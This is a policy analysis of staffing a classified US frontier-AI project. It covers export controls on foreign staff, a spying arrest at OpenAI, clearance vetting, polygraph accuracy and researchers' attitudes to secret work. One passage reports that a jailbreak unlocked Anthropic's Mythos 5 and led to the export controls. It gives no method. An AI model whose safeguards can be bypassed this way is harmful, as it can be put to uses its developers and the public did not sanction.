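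Mulligan wants a fast track to citizenship for foreign AI workers, whom she described as a strategic national asset. This would require an act of Congress, and unless the law also sped up green cards, it would help only those who already have one. The law could raise the share of researchers willing to join as well as the share eligible, since many would value a passport more than another pay rise. But China and India don't allow dual citizenship, so researchers from either country who became American would give up their original nationality and might need a visa to visit their parents. Some newly eligible researchers would also run into trouble later, in security clearance adjudication, because their parents would still live abroad.

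### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Export law gave the government a much quicker way to separate foreign researchers from frontier models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a letter to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter put both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a license to send them abroad or to let a foreign person use them, even in its own offices.

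According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the letter followed a report from Amazon to the administration about a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and White House officials worried that China could get access to the model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying system, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and released Mythos 5 to far fewer customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not sent it detailed written support for its position. The article describes the government's action as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

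Anthropic switched both models off that night but kept Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models available. The company and the Commerce Department then negotiated for about two weeks, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security points out that the settlement covered only those two models and nothing prevents a similar letter about another company's next model.

Before the jailbreak, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Companies objected, and officials left the idea out of an executive order in June. The companies therefore had enough influence to stop a general rule, but they could not prevent a letter that had a similar effect on one company soon afterwards.

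It is unclear which of Anthropic's employees the letter covered. The Commerce Department's regulations normally exclude permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from the term "foreign person", so a green-card holder can work with controlled technology without a license. But Fortune (2026) reported that the letter included Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company's public post as referring to "any foreign national". If officials used their usual definition, the letter affected fewer people than a clearance requirement would, because clearance rules also exclude green-card holders.

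The episode shows that officials can separate a company's foreign staff from its best models without a new law, a contract or background checks. It is much weaker evidence of how the research would be affected. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have said how many employees lost access, what work stopped, or whether anyone resigned. The controls lasted 18 days, and researchers can wait that long or work on something else without looking for another job. The letter was also aimed mainly at product users. Anthropic shut down the models because it couldn't sort millions of customers by nationality, but it could sort its employees using their hiring forms. A rule that covered only staff would be easier to obey, and so probably easier to keep in force for years.

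### The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan

Four months later the argument turned to spying inside the companies. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder at OpenAI. He had been a permanent resident since September 2020 and had worked at the company since July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The thumb-sized device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

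In a later filing, summarized in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors quote messages from a member of the Saudi royal family urging Alfozan to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. He agreed, but said he would wait until his shares vested. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and had granted him $2.2 million in equity. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. Investigators recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, and prosecutors say dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI.

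Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not espionage. The charge carries up to five years in prison. In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. In a later filing, on November 23, they wrote that many of the recordings contained discussions of what may be trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making them, as The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

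On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for December 3. The court has scheduled the trial for January 20, 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

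A clearance requirement would have kept Alfozan out of a classified company lab, but perhaps only for a few more months. He had a naturalization interview on November 6, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). As a citizen he would have been eligible for a clearance, and the government would then have depended on its background investigation for protection. Applicants are asked to report close and continuing contact with foreigners on the clearance questionnaire, so an investigator would have had reason to ask about the Saudi royal if Alfozan had listed him. A fast track to citizenship would make more people eligible sooner and give investigators more such cases to judge.

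One arrest is a poor measure of how risky foreign employees are. Arrests and convictions remain rare compared with the number of foreigners who work at American technology companies, according to the Washington Post. Those figures leave out spies who are never caught and foreign employees who refused to spy and reported the approach.

### The argument over whom to hire

The arrest renewed calls for the industry to hire Americans. On October 14, the day after the Justice Department announced the case, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued on X that companies should focus on hiring US citizens. An OpenAI employee told the Washington Post that colleagues had discussed on the company's internal messaging system whether the Trump administration might now press OpenAI to stop hiring foreigners. As of early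 December, the administration does not appear to have issued any such rule.

Officials were already worried about Chinese staff in particular. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability. In June, two Republican senators asked the Energy Department to limit Chinese nationals' access to its national laboratories (*Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*, 2026).

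The Pentagon made the most specific complaint about a frontier company in March, when a court statement by Emil Michael raised concerns about Anthropic staff with ties to China. The statement was meant to help win a case, so it may overstate how much the concern mattered inside the department. But Michael now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and "ties to China" is a much looser test than citizenship. It could cover an American citizen whose parents live in Chengdu, or a Malaysian engineer who once worked in Shenzhen. Chinese-American scientists who remember the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, may not feel that their citizenship protects them.

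The law would limit a company that wanted to follow Luckey's advice, because employers generally may not reject a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum for not being a citizen. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export rules forbade it. The department dropped the case in 2025. The law also bars employers from favoring temporary visa holders over US workers. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle claims that it had done so when it sponsored employees for green cards, according to Captain Compliance's *DOJ Settles with OpenAI for $3.2 Million Over Alleged Discrimination*.

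The ban on preferring citizens has an exception for jobs where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. A company lab could therefore limit jobs to citizens once the government had classified its work. Until then, a company that expected classification would still have to consider green-card holders on equal terms, and would keep hiring and training people it might later have to move off its most important models.

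## Polygraph tests and other grounds for refusal

Citizens are eligible for a clearance, but officials may refuse them. The earlier staffing example assumed that 90 percent of eligible researchers would pass vetting. Whether that is realistic depends on the polygraph, if a project uses one, and on how adjudicators treat foreign relatives, drug use and finances.

### Who has to take a polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer questions. A clearance doesn't in itself require one, even at Top Secret. Under *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), the government-wide policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), each agency head decides whether to use polygraphs in vetting.

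Agencies use two main screening tests. The counterintelligence test covers spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unreported foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government systems. The expanded-scope test, which most people still call "full-scope", also covers crime, drugs and lies on security forms, so it might worry even a researcher who has never met a foreign agent.

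Jones, in *CI vs. Full-Scope Polygraph*, a 2026 guide for job seekers, writes that parts of the Pentagon can require a counterintelligence polygraph for designated posts involving Top Secret information. Typical cases include intelligence posts, special access programs and people who need SCI access before their investigation ends. She found no agency that publishes which test it requires, and no official source for the common claim that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require the full-scope test. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been more open about its requirements for contractors. From 2017 it required a counterintelligence test for all contractors whose work involved SCI, according to a notice quoted in *DIA to Require All Contractors with SCI Access*, a post on a site that campaigns against polygraphs.

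A classified company lab working at Top Secret could therefore avoid polygraphs if the agency supervising it didn't want them. A government project that used SCI or ran as a special access program would be much more likely to require them. AI companies mostly can't use polygraphs to vet their own staff, because a 1988 law stops most private employers from screening people with them. The law does let the government test certain contractors' employees, including those with access to Top Secret information.

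### How examiners ask and score the questions

Examiners ask yes-or-no questions. Some are about the matter being investigated, such as whether the person has ever given classified information to someone unauthorized. Others are control questions, which in the most common kind of test are meant to make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether the person has ever lied to a friend. The examiner compares the person's physical reactions to the two kinds of question. The theory is that a spy will react more strongly to the question about secrets, and an honest person to the control question.

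A polygraph measures arousal, and the examiner has to infer from it whether the person is lying. That inference is weak because an honest person may also react strongly to a question that could end their career.

Jones lists five opinions that a polygraph examiner can give under Pentagon rules, including "No Deception Indicated" and "Significant Response". None is officially a pass or a fail. A second reviewer has to confirm the examiner's opinion before it becomes official. If officials can't resolve a test, the person should get another. Someone who refuses a test doesn't automatically lose their clearance, but the Pentagon can keep them out of a post that requires the test.

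### The 2003 review

The most influential independent assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the Energy Department paid for. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only four then asked general questions like those agencies use for screening. The committee found just one field study of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The National Research Council called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

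It concluded that tests about specific incidents detect lies much better than chance but far from perfectly, at least among people who haven't trained to beat them. Screening tests are almost certainly less accurate because their questions are vague. Someone being screened may not know whether a careless remark at a conference counts as disclosing classified information.

Even a fairly accurate test does badly when very few of the people tested are guilty. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It thought 0.90 was more than real screening could achieve. Officials could set the test to be strict, so that it caught most spies, or lenient, so that it flagged few innocent people. The table shows the committee's results and what the same rates would produce in a staff of 1,000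 that includes one spy.

| Staff | Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with 10 spies | Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| 10,000, with 10 spies | Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| 1,000, with 1 spy | Strict | 0.8 | 0.2 | 160 |
| 1,000, with 1 spy | Lenient | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

In the smaller group, 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of catching the spy. Only about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy on the strict setting, and about one in 20 on the lenient setting. Frontier companies might employ more spies than the weapons laboratories do, since the government has never vetted most of their staff. If ten of the 1,000 were spies, the strict test would catch eight of them but also fail 158 innocent people. Failing would then be stronger evidence of spying, but about 19 of every 20 people who failed would still be innocent.

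The strict setting would also reduce recruitment. If officials refused everyone who failed the test, the share of eligible researchers who passed vetting would fall from 90 to about 76 percent, and the project in the earlier example would hire 227 people instead of 270. If results were independent, ten innocent researchers on one team would have a 17 percent chance of all passing, compared with 96 percent on the lenient setting.

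Agencies probably use something close to the lenient setting. Kyle McSlarrow, then Deputy Energy Secretary, told a Senate hearing that his department's rate of positive results was "far smaller" than the strict example's 16 percent, but he would not give the figure in public (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the review, replied that tests producing so few false alarms would miss most serious spies. A project that followed the department's practice would therefore lose few innocent researchers to the polygraph but couldn't rely on it to find a spy.

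The few people it did lose might not be a random sample. The National Research Council reported evidence that truthful people can react in ways that look like lying if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. A Chinese-born American who knows that officials regard people like her as a risk might fit both descriptions. The committee didn't estimate the size of this effect.

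Later research hasn't improved the polygraph's standing much. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the evidence on tests that use control questions, a method both had long criticized. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 findings still held.

### Why agencies still use it

Officials mostly defend the polygraph as a way to get people to confess and to discourage spies from applying. *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (McSlarrow, 2003) gives the most detailed public list of successes. McSlarrow, who had read classified summaries from other agencies, said screening had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and had led some employees to admit giving classified information to foreign intelligence officers, and others to admit planning espionage. He said some of these admissions had let agencies break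 up relationships with foreign intelligence officers.

Fienberg's committee had heard many such stories but never received documents that would let it check them. It also found no scientific evidence that the test deters spies, though it thought some deterrence was likely. Both effects depend on people believing that the test works. AI researchers can read the 2003 review, so the polygraph may deter them less than it deters other applicants.

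The American Polygraph Association argues that the test is accurate, citing 80 research projects since 1980 that put accuracy between 80 and 98 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The association concedes that most of these projects concern specific incidents, but sees no reason why accuracy would fall much in screening, because the instrument records the same bodily reactions. The CIA has also cited classified research that supports the test.

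McSlarrow's best argument was that every vetting method makes mistakes. Officials investigate anonymous tips without assuming they are true, and he proposed treating a failed polygraph the same way. The National Research Council also said that, if agencies kept using the test, a bad result should only lead to further investigation. But it warned that investigators have no more accurate test to settle the matter, so an innocent researcher could wait months while they searched for nonexistent evidence.

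### The Energy Department's weapons scientists

The best precedent for imposing polygraphs on reluctant scientists comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the late 1990s, American officials suspected that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information but never with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count.

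The Energy Department began polygraph screening of about 800 people in high-risk programs in March 1999. That autumn Congress told it to cover 13,000. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson tried to keep the number near 800, but Congress added everyone with SCI access the next year, and by 2003 the rules could have covered more than 20,000 people.

The scientists objected mainly that the tests were scientifically unsound. *Polygraphs and Security*, published in October 1999 by a group of senior staff at Sandia National Laboratories, found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that polygraphs could identify "subversives". The group predicted that national security was "likely to decrease" if the department went ahead with the tests (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Polygraph Policy*). Some employees wore buttons reading "Just Say No to Polygraphs", according to Government Executive's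 *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000). Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia, told the magazine that staff felt like "widgets rather than highly trained scientists and engineers". A House intelligence committee panel that visited the laboratories found attitudes ranging from reasoned doubt to irrational hostility, though it considered the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence.

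The evidence on recruitment and retention is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted how many people left because of polygraphs. Iacono (2001) told senators that scientists he met at Los Alamos worried about senior colleagues retiring early and promising young scientists turning down jobs to avoid the test. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico heard from many employees who questioned whether they wanted to keep doing national security work. Zelicoff left Sandia in 2003, and *The Polygraph vs. National Security* quotes a fellow campaigner against polygraphs who says Zelicoff was driven to resign. McSlarrow knew of a couple of people who had moved to other jobs within the department's laboratories, but he told the Senate he couldn't say that the workforce was no longer up to its task.

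In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the laboratories, ended an earlier polygraph program partly because false positives were hurting morale and recruitment.

Opposition from scientists and senators, together with the 2003 review, eventually led the Department of Energy to cut back its polygraph testing. McSlarrow proposed reducing mandatory tests to about 4,500 people, with random tests for some of another 6,000. The department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and replaced routine polygraphs with broader evaluations. The department now tests people only for a specific reason, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship, a request from another agency or random selection. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in the first year or so and adopted a policy of not refusing anyone access solely because of a polygraph result.

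*Positive and Negative Predictive Values of Polygraphs* (Zelicoff, 2007) reports that thousands of tests over six years found no spies. This doesn't settle whether the program was useful, because the laboratories may have had few or no spies, or the tests may have missed them. An AI project would probably face stronger resistance than the laboratories did, because the weapons scientists already held clearances and had chosen secret work, and most of the work they were trained for existed only at a few government sites.

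### Foreign relatives and property

Most clearance decisions don't involve a polygraph. Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines, and the one on foreign influence would probably matter most for AI researchers. Under it, adjudicators assess whether a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through relatives, friends or property abroad. They consider the country, the relative's job, how often the applicant and relative are in touch, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are.

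A naturalized citizen whose parents are retired teachers in Toronto would rarely have a problem. If the parents lived in Chengdu, the applicant would have to persuade an adjudicator that they would not give in to threats against their parents. The Pentagon's administrative judges have often called this a heavy burden in cases involving China. Applicants with relatives in China sometimes win, usually when they have lived in the United States for decades, have a spouse and children there, and have limited contact with the relatives. Many AI researchers are in their twenties or thirties and speak to their parents every week.

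Researchers' wealth could help them with the rest of this guideline, because adjudicators look at how much a foreign asset matters to its owner. A $300,000 apartment in Shanghai would be a serious source of pressure on someone with little else, but it is only 3 percent of the wealth of a researcher with $10 million.

### Drugs

Marijuana has been legal for adults in California since 2016, but clearances depend on federal law, which still forbids recreational use. Agencies may not clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, but they have more freedom to excuse past use. In December 2021 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself. Her guidance said adjudicators should consider how often the person used it and whether they are likely to do so again, and that agencies should tell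 applicants to stop once vetting begins.

A researcher who smoked cannabis at weekends and stopped before applying would therefore probably be fine, though a long habit or very recent use could still cause trouble. The memo's leniency didn't cover psychedelics or stimulants taken without a prescription, which some technology workers also use. The memo also warned that investing directly in a cannabis business could count against an applicant, which an engineer who makes small investments in friends' start-ups might not expect.

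Lying about drugs is often worse than having used them, because adjudicators treat a false answer as evidence of untrustworthiness. An expanded-scope polygraph makes lying riskier, since the examiner would ask about both the drug use and the answers on the form.

These rules would reduce the number of researchers willing to seek a clearance as well as the number who pass. Someone who expects to use cannabis again would have to give it up for as long as they held the clearance.

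### Money and outside interests

Debt is the most common issue in the published clearance decisions on contractors' employees, but it should trouble few frontier researchers. Wealth can also raise questions, because adjudicators look for money that an applicant can't explain. Company shares come with paperwork, so even sudden wealth from them is easy to document. Unpaid taxes would be a bigger problem, for instance when a researcher owes tax on shares that they haven't been able to sell.

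Business ties could cause more difficulty. The guideline on outside activities covers paid or unpaid work for foreign governments, companies and citizens. It might affect a researcher who advises a start-up in Singapore, or a citizen with a stake in a fund like the one Alfozan belonged to, whose partners include a Saudi prince. Researchers could often resolve the concern by giving up the role or selling the stake, but they couldn't do the same if the concern were a parent.

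Adjudicators also consider how applicants have handled confidential information, including a private employer's. A researcher who took code or documents when moving between AI companies would have to explain it, even if the former employer never sued.

### Refusals and appeals

Officials publish far more about how long clearances take than about how many they refuse. In the early 2010s, the intelligence director's annual reports to Congress gave refusal rates by intelligence agency, which ranged from almost zero to a little under 10 percent. These rates leave out applicants who withdrew or whom an agency dropped before adjudication. The government doesn't publish rates by profession, so the 90 percent pass rate in the staffing example is a guess. It may be too high for AI researchers, since so many of them have relatives abroad.

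Jones explains in *What DCSA Actually Does* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can grant or suspend a contractor employee's clearance, but a refusal has to go through a formal process that starts with a Statement of Reasons. The employee can reply in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer and witnesses, and can appeal an unfavorable decision to a board. Contractors' employees gained the right to a hearing in 1960, after the Supreme Court ruled for an aeronautical engineer who had lost his job along with his clearance.

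The process can take many months, during which a researcher whose work has become classified usually can't see the material. A researcher refused access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) has to use a separate appeal inside the agency responsible, with weaker rights to a hearing. Courts can check whether officials followed their own procedures, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision they have generally refused to judge whether someone deserved a clearance.

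People who are refused a clearance can usually apply again after a year, but they have to disclose the refusal on later security questionnaires. A researcher who expects a difficult case might reasonably decide not to apply.

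## Whether researchers would accept secret work

Some researchers who could get a clearance would not want one. The staffing example used 60 percent for w, the share of people cleared by vetting who would take the job. That share depends on what they would have to give up and what they think the government would do with their work.

### What a cleared researcher gives up

Everyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also agree to let the government review anything they write that might touch on it before they publish, even after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the earnings from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without this review, even though the government had not argued in that case that the book contained secrets. An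 AI researcher might have to submit conference papers, blog posts and perhaps a résumé. A three-month review could make a paper on a new training method worthless, because someone else would probably have published the idea by then.

Researchers would also have to keep classified work secret after changing jobs. A researcher who learned a classified method and then joined a start-up could not use it there, or confirm that it worked even if a laboratory in Beijing published the same idea. Companies also forbid former employees to take trade secrets with them, but a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, whereas classified information stays classified until an official releases it.

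Researchers would also have to do classified work in approved rooms, usually without their phones, so they could rarely work from home. They would have to report trips abroad, usually in advance, and close foreign friends. They could no longer talk through a problem with a former classmate at another company, as many AI researchers do now within the limits their employers set. Those conversations are also one way researchers find their next job.

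Pay would fall sharply for researchers who became federal employees. The main federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, although some special hiring programs pay more. National laboratories set their own salaries and typically advertise posts for experienced scientists at around $150,000 to $250,000. Alfozan's salary and equity at OpenAI were worth about $935,000 a year, if the equity vested evenly over four years. Moving to a $200,000 government job would cost someone in his position about $2.9 million over four years. The most sought-after researchers earn many times what he did.

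Conflict-of-interest rules might also make a new federal employee sell company shares. The tax code lets officials postpone the capital gains tax when they sell for this reason, but that doesn't help if nobody is allowed to buy the shares. Staying on a company's payroll would avoid most of these losses, but not the limits on publishing and travel.

### What AI professionals said in 2020

The most detailed survey on this subject, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), is now six years old. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals how they felt about projects funded by the Department of Defense. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and emailed a random sample of about 4,000 between March and May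 2020. Only 160 replied, a response rate of 4 percent.

About 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative. The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts their employer might bid for and said whether they would be willing to work on it.

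| Imaginary contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers | 19 | 42% |
| All five contracts together | 118 | 64% |

The other two contracts covered headsets for a joint effort with allies and software for the Pentagon's own offices. The groups were so small that the 42 percent for the headsets represents eight people, and the true share among similar professionals could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Respondents were clearly more willing to do relief work than battlefield work, but the survey was too small to measure how much more.

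The most common drawback respondents cited was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. Many also cited clearance requirements and limits on publishing, but they were mostly people who otherwise liked the idea of Pentagon work. Only one of the 17 respondents with negative views chose clearance requirements as a drawback. Most opponents of military work would therefore probably refuse whether or not it was secret, and secrecy would mainly deter people who might otherwise have joined.

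More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US military to do so. This favors the company-run projects that Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers prefer. It also suggests that who leads a project would affect recruitment, since respondents who trusted the government more were more positive about working for the Pentagon.

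CSET later compared these results with a RAND Corporation survey and found that most technology professionals in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects. But both surveys predate ChatGPT, the Georgetown survey also predates Anthropic, and neither sampled the staff of frontier companies as a group. The Georgetown survey asked about Pentagon funding, which often pays for unclassified research. It didn't ask whether people would accept a clearance, move to a remote site or let the government read their papers before publication, so its 64 percent probably overestimates how many would join a classified project.

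### Google staff and Project Maven

Many Google employees objected when the company took on military AI work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 about 4,000 employees, according to press reports at the time, signed a letter to the chief executive saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people reportedly resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons.

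The Maven protest showed researchers' influence, but it is weak evidence that they are willing to leave. More than 300 people signed the protest letter for every one who resigned, and most signers had no part in the project and risked little by objecting.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number of signatures later reached about 1,000. This time the company didn't give way, and management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military.

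A former employee who had resigned over Maven told the magazine that layoffs had left technology workers with less influence, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organize. Rivals had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have given the work to a competitor. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some employees hadn't heard about the deal and that the company had never clearly told them about it. The smaller protest therefore doesn't show that employees had become happier with military work.

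According to the magazine's summary, that researcher also worried that Google's models might end up in dangerous uses that employees "cannot see or verify". Secrecy can make such worries worse. In an article on its 2020 survey, CSET argued that the Pentagon's habit of hiding its AI work led professionals to question its motives. A clearance would let a few employees check for themselves, but they couldn't tell their colleagues what they found.

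### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had worked for the government since 2024, but in February 2026 it got into a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other contractors. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favor, calling the Pentagon's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. The dispute continues.

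Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. In a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder reported nearly 50 initial signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly 1,000 signers after the Pentagon imposed the label. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's limits. Some employees of rival companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy, Fortune (2026) reported in March.

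These protests were about what the military could do with the models. None called for the companies to stop classified work or refuse clearances for their staff. Anthropic itself objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because it thought current models were too unreliable for them, and said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. A classified project might therefore recruit many of the signers if its leaders made credible promises about the two uses. But that would be hard if the project were run by the same officials who punished Anthropic for asking for such promises, and the signers would have no independent way to check whether officials kept them.

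### Cleared employees at the companies

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use the company's models on classified networks, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI says it keeps control of the safeguards and runs the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. After criticism, it added wording on March 2 that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

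OpenAI's announcement is direct evidence that a frontier company expects some of its researchers to hold clearances. These include safety and alignment researchers, whom jhallard expects to be the first to leave a company under government pressure. Some may see a clearance as the only way to check how the military uses their models. OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers have agreed, or whether it had already found them when it signed.

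xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms. These deals ask very little of most employees. The lack of mass resignations at OpenAI or Google is therefore good evidence that researchers tolerate cleared support, and weak evidence about a classified company lab. The OpenAI deal still caused enough anger that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

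### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't ask for a pause now. People could easily mistake the statement for support for a government project.

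The total soon reached 1,224 signers, thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By Andrew Trask's count, also cited there, signers made up 9.8 percent of the staff listed on LinkedIn at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Many senior people signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude. A classified project would want people like them, so their views matter more than the small percentages suggest.

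The letter's signers agreed to request international cooperation, whereas most advocates of a classified project have a race against China in mind. The letter doesn't mention classification, clearances or government ownership. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments from the letter's website, in which signers express very different views of government power. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic thinks an elected government should have a crucial role in coordinating the companies. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he is "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in too few hands. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems out of sight and into the hands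 of a select few, which is close to what a classified project would do.

Some signers might accept clearances to help verify a slowdown. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, American officials would need experts who could compare China's claims with secret intelligence about its data centers. A researcher who wants a slowdown could see that work as useful, but would have no reason to feel the same about a secret effort to train a stronger model faster.

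### The secrecy that companies already impose

The leading companies stopped publishing most of their advances only in the past few years. Fist, Khan and colleagues recall in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities grow with its size, data and computing power, in 2022. The companies have kept growing since becoming more secretive. Anthropic's staff increased more than fivefold in under two years, although that includes many people who don't do research. A researcher who joined in 2025 probably didn't expect to publish their best work.

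The companies enforce these rules. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three more researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, because an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. In a published letter, the three argued that the abrupt firings could leave employees uncertain of the rules and discourage researchers from raising safety concerns, The Straits Times reported. A Jasmine Wang at OpenAI had signed the July letter and commented that companies' incentives had to change.

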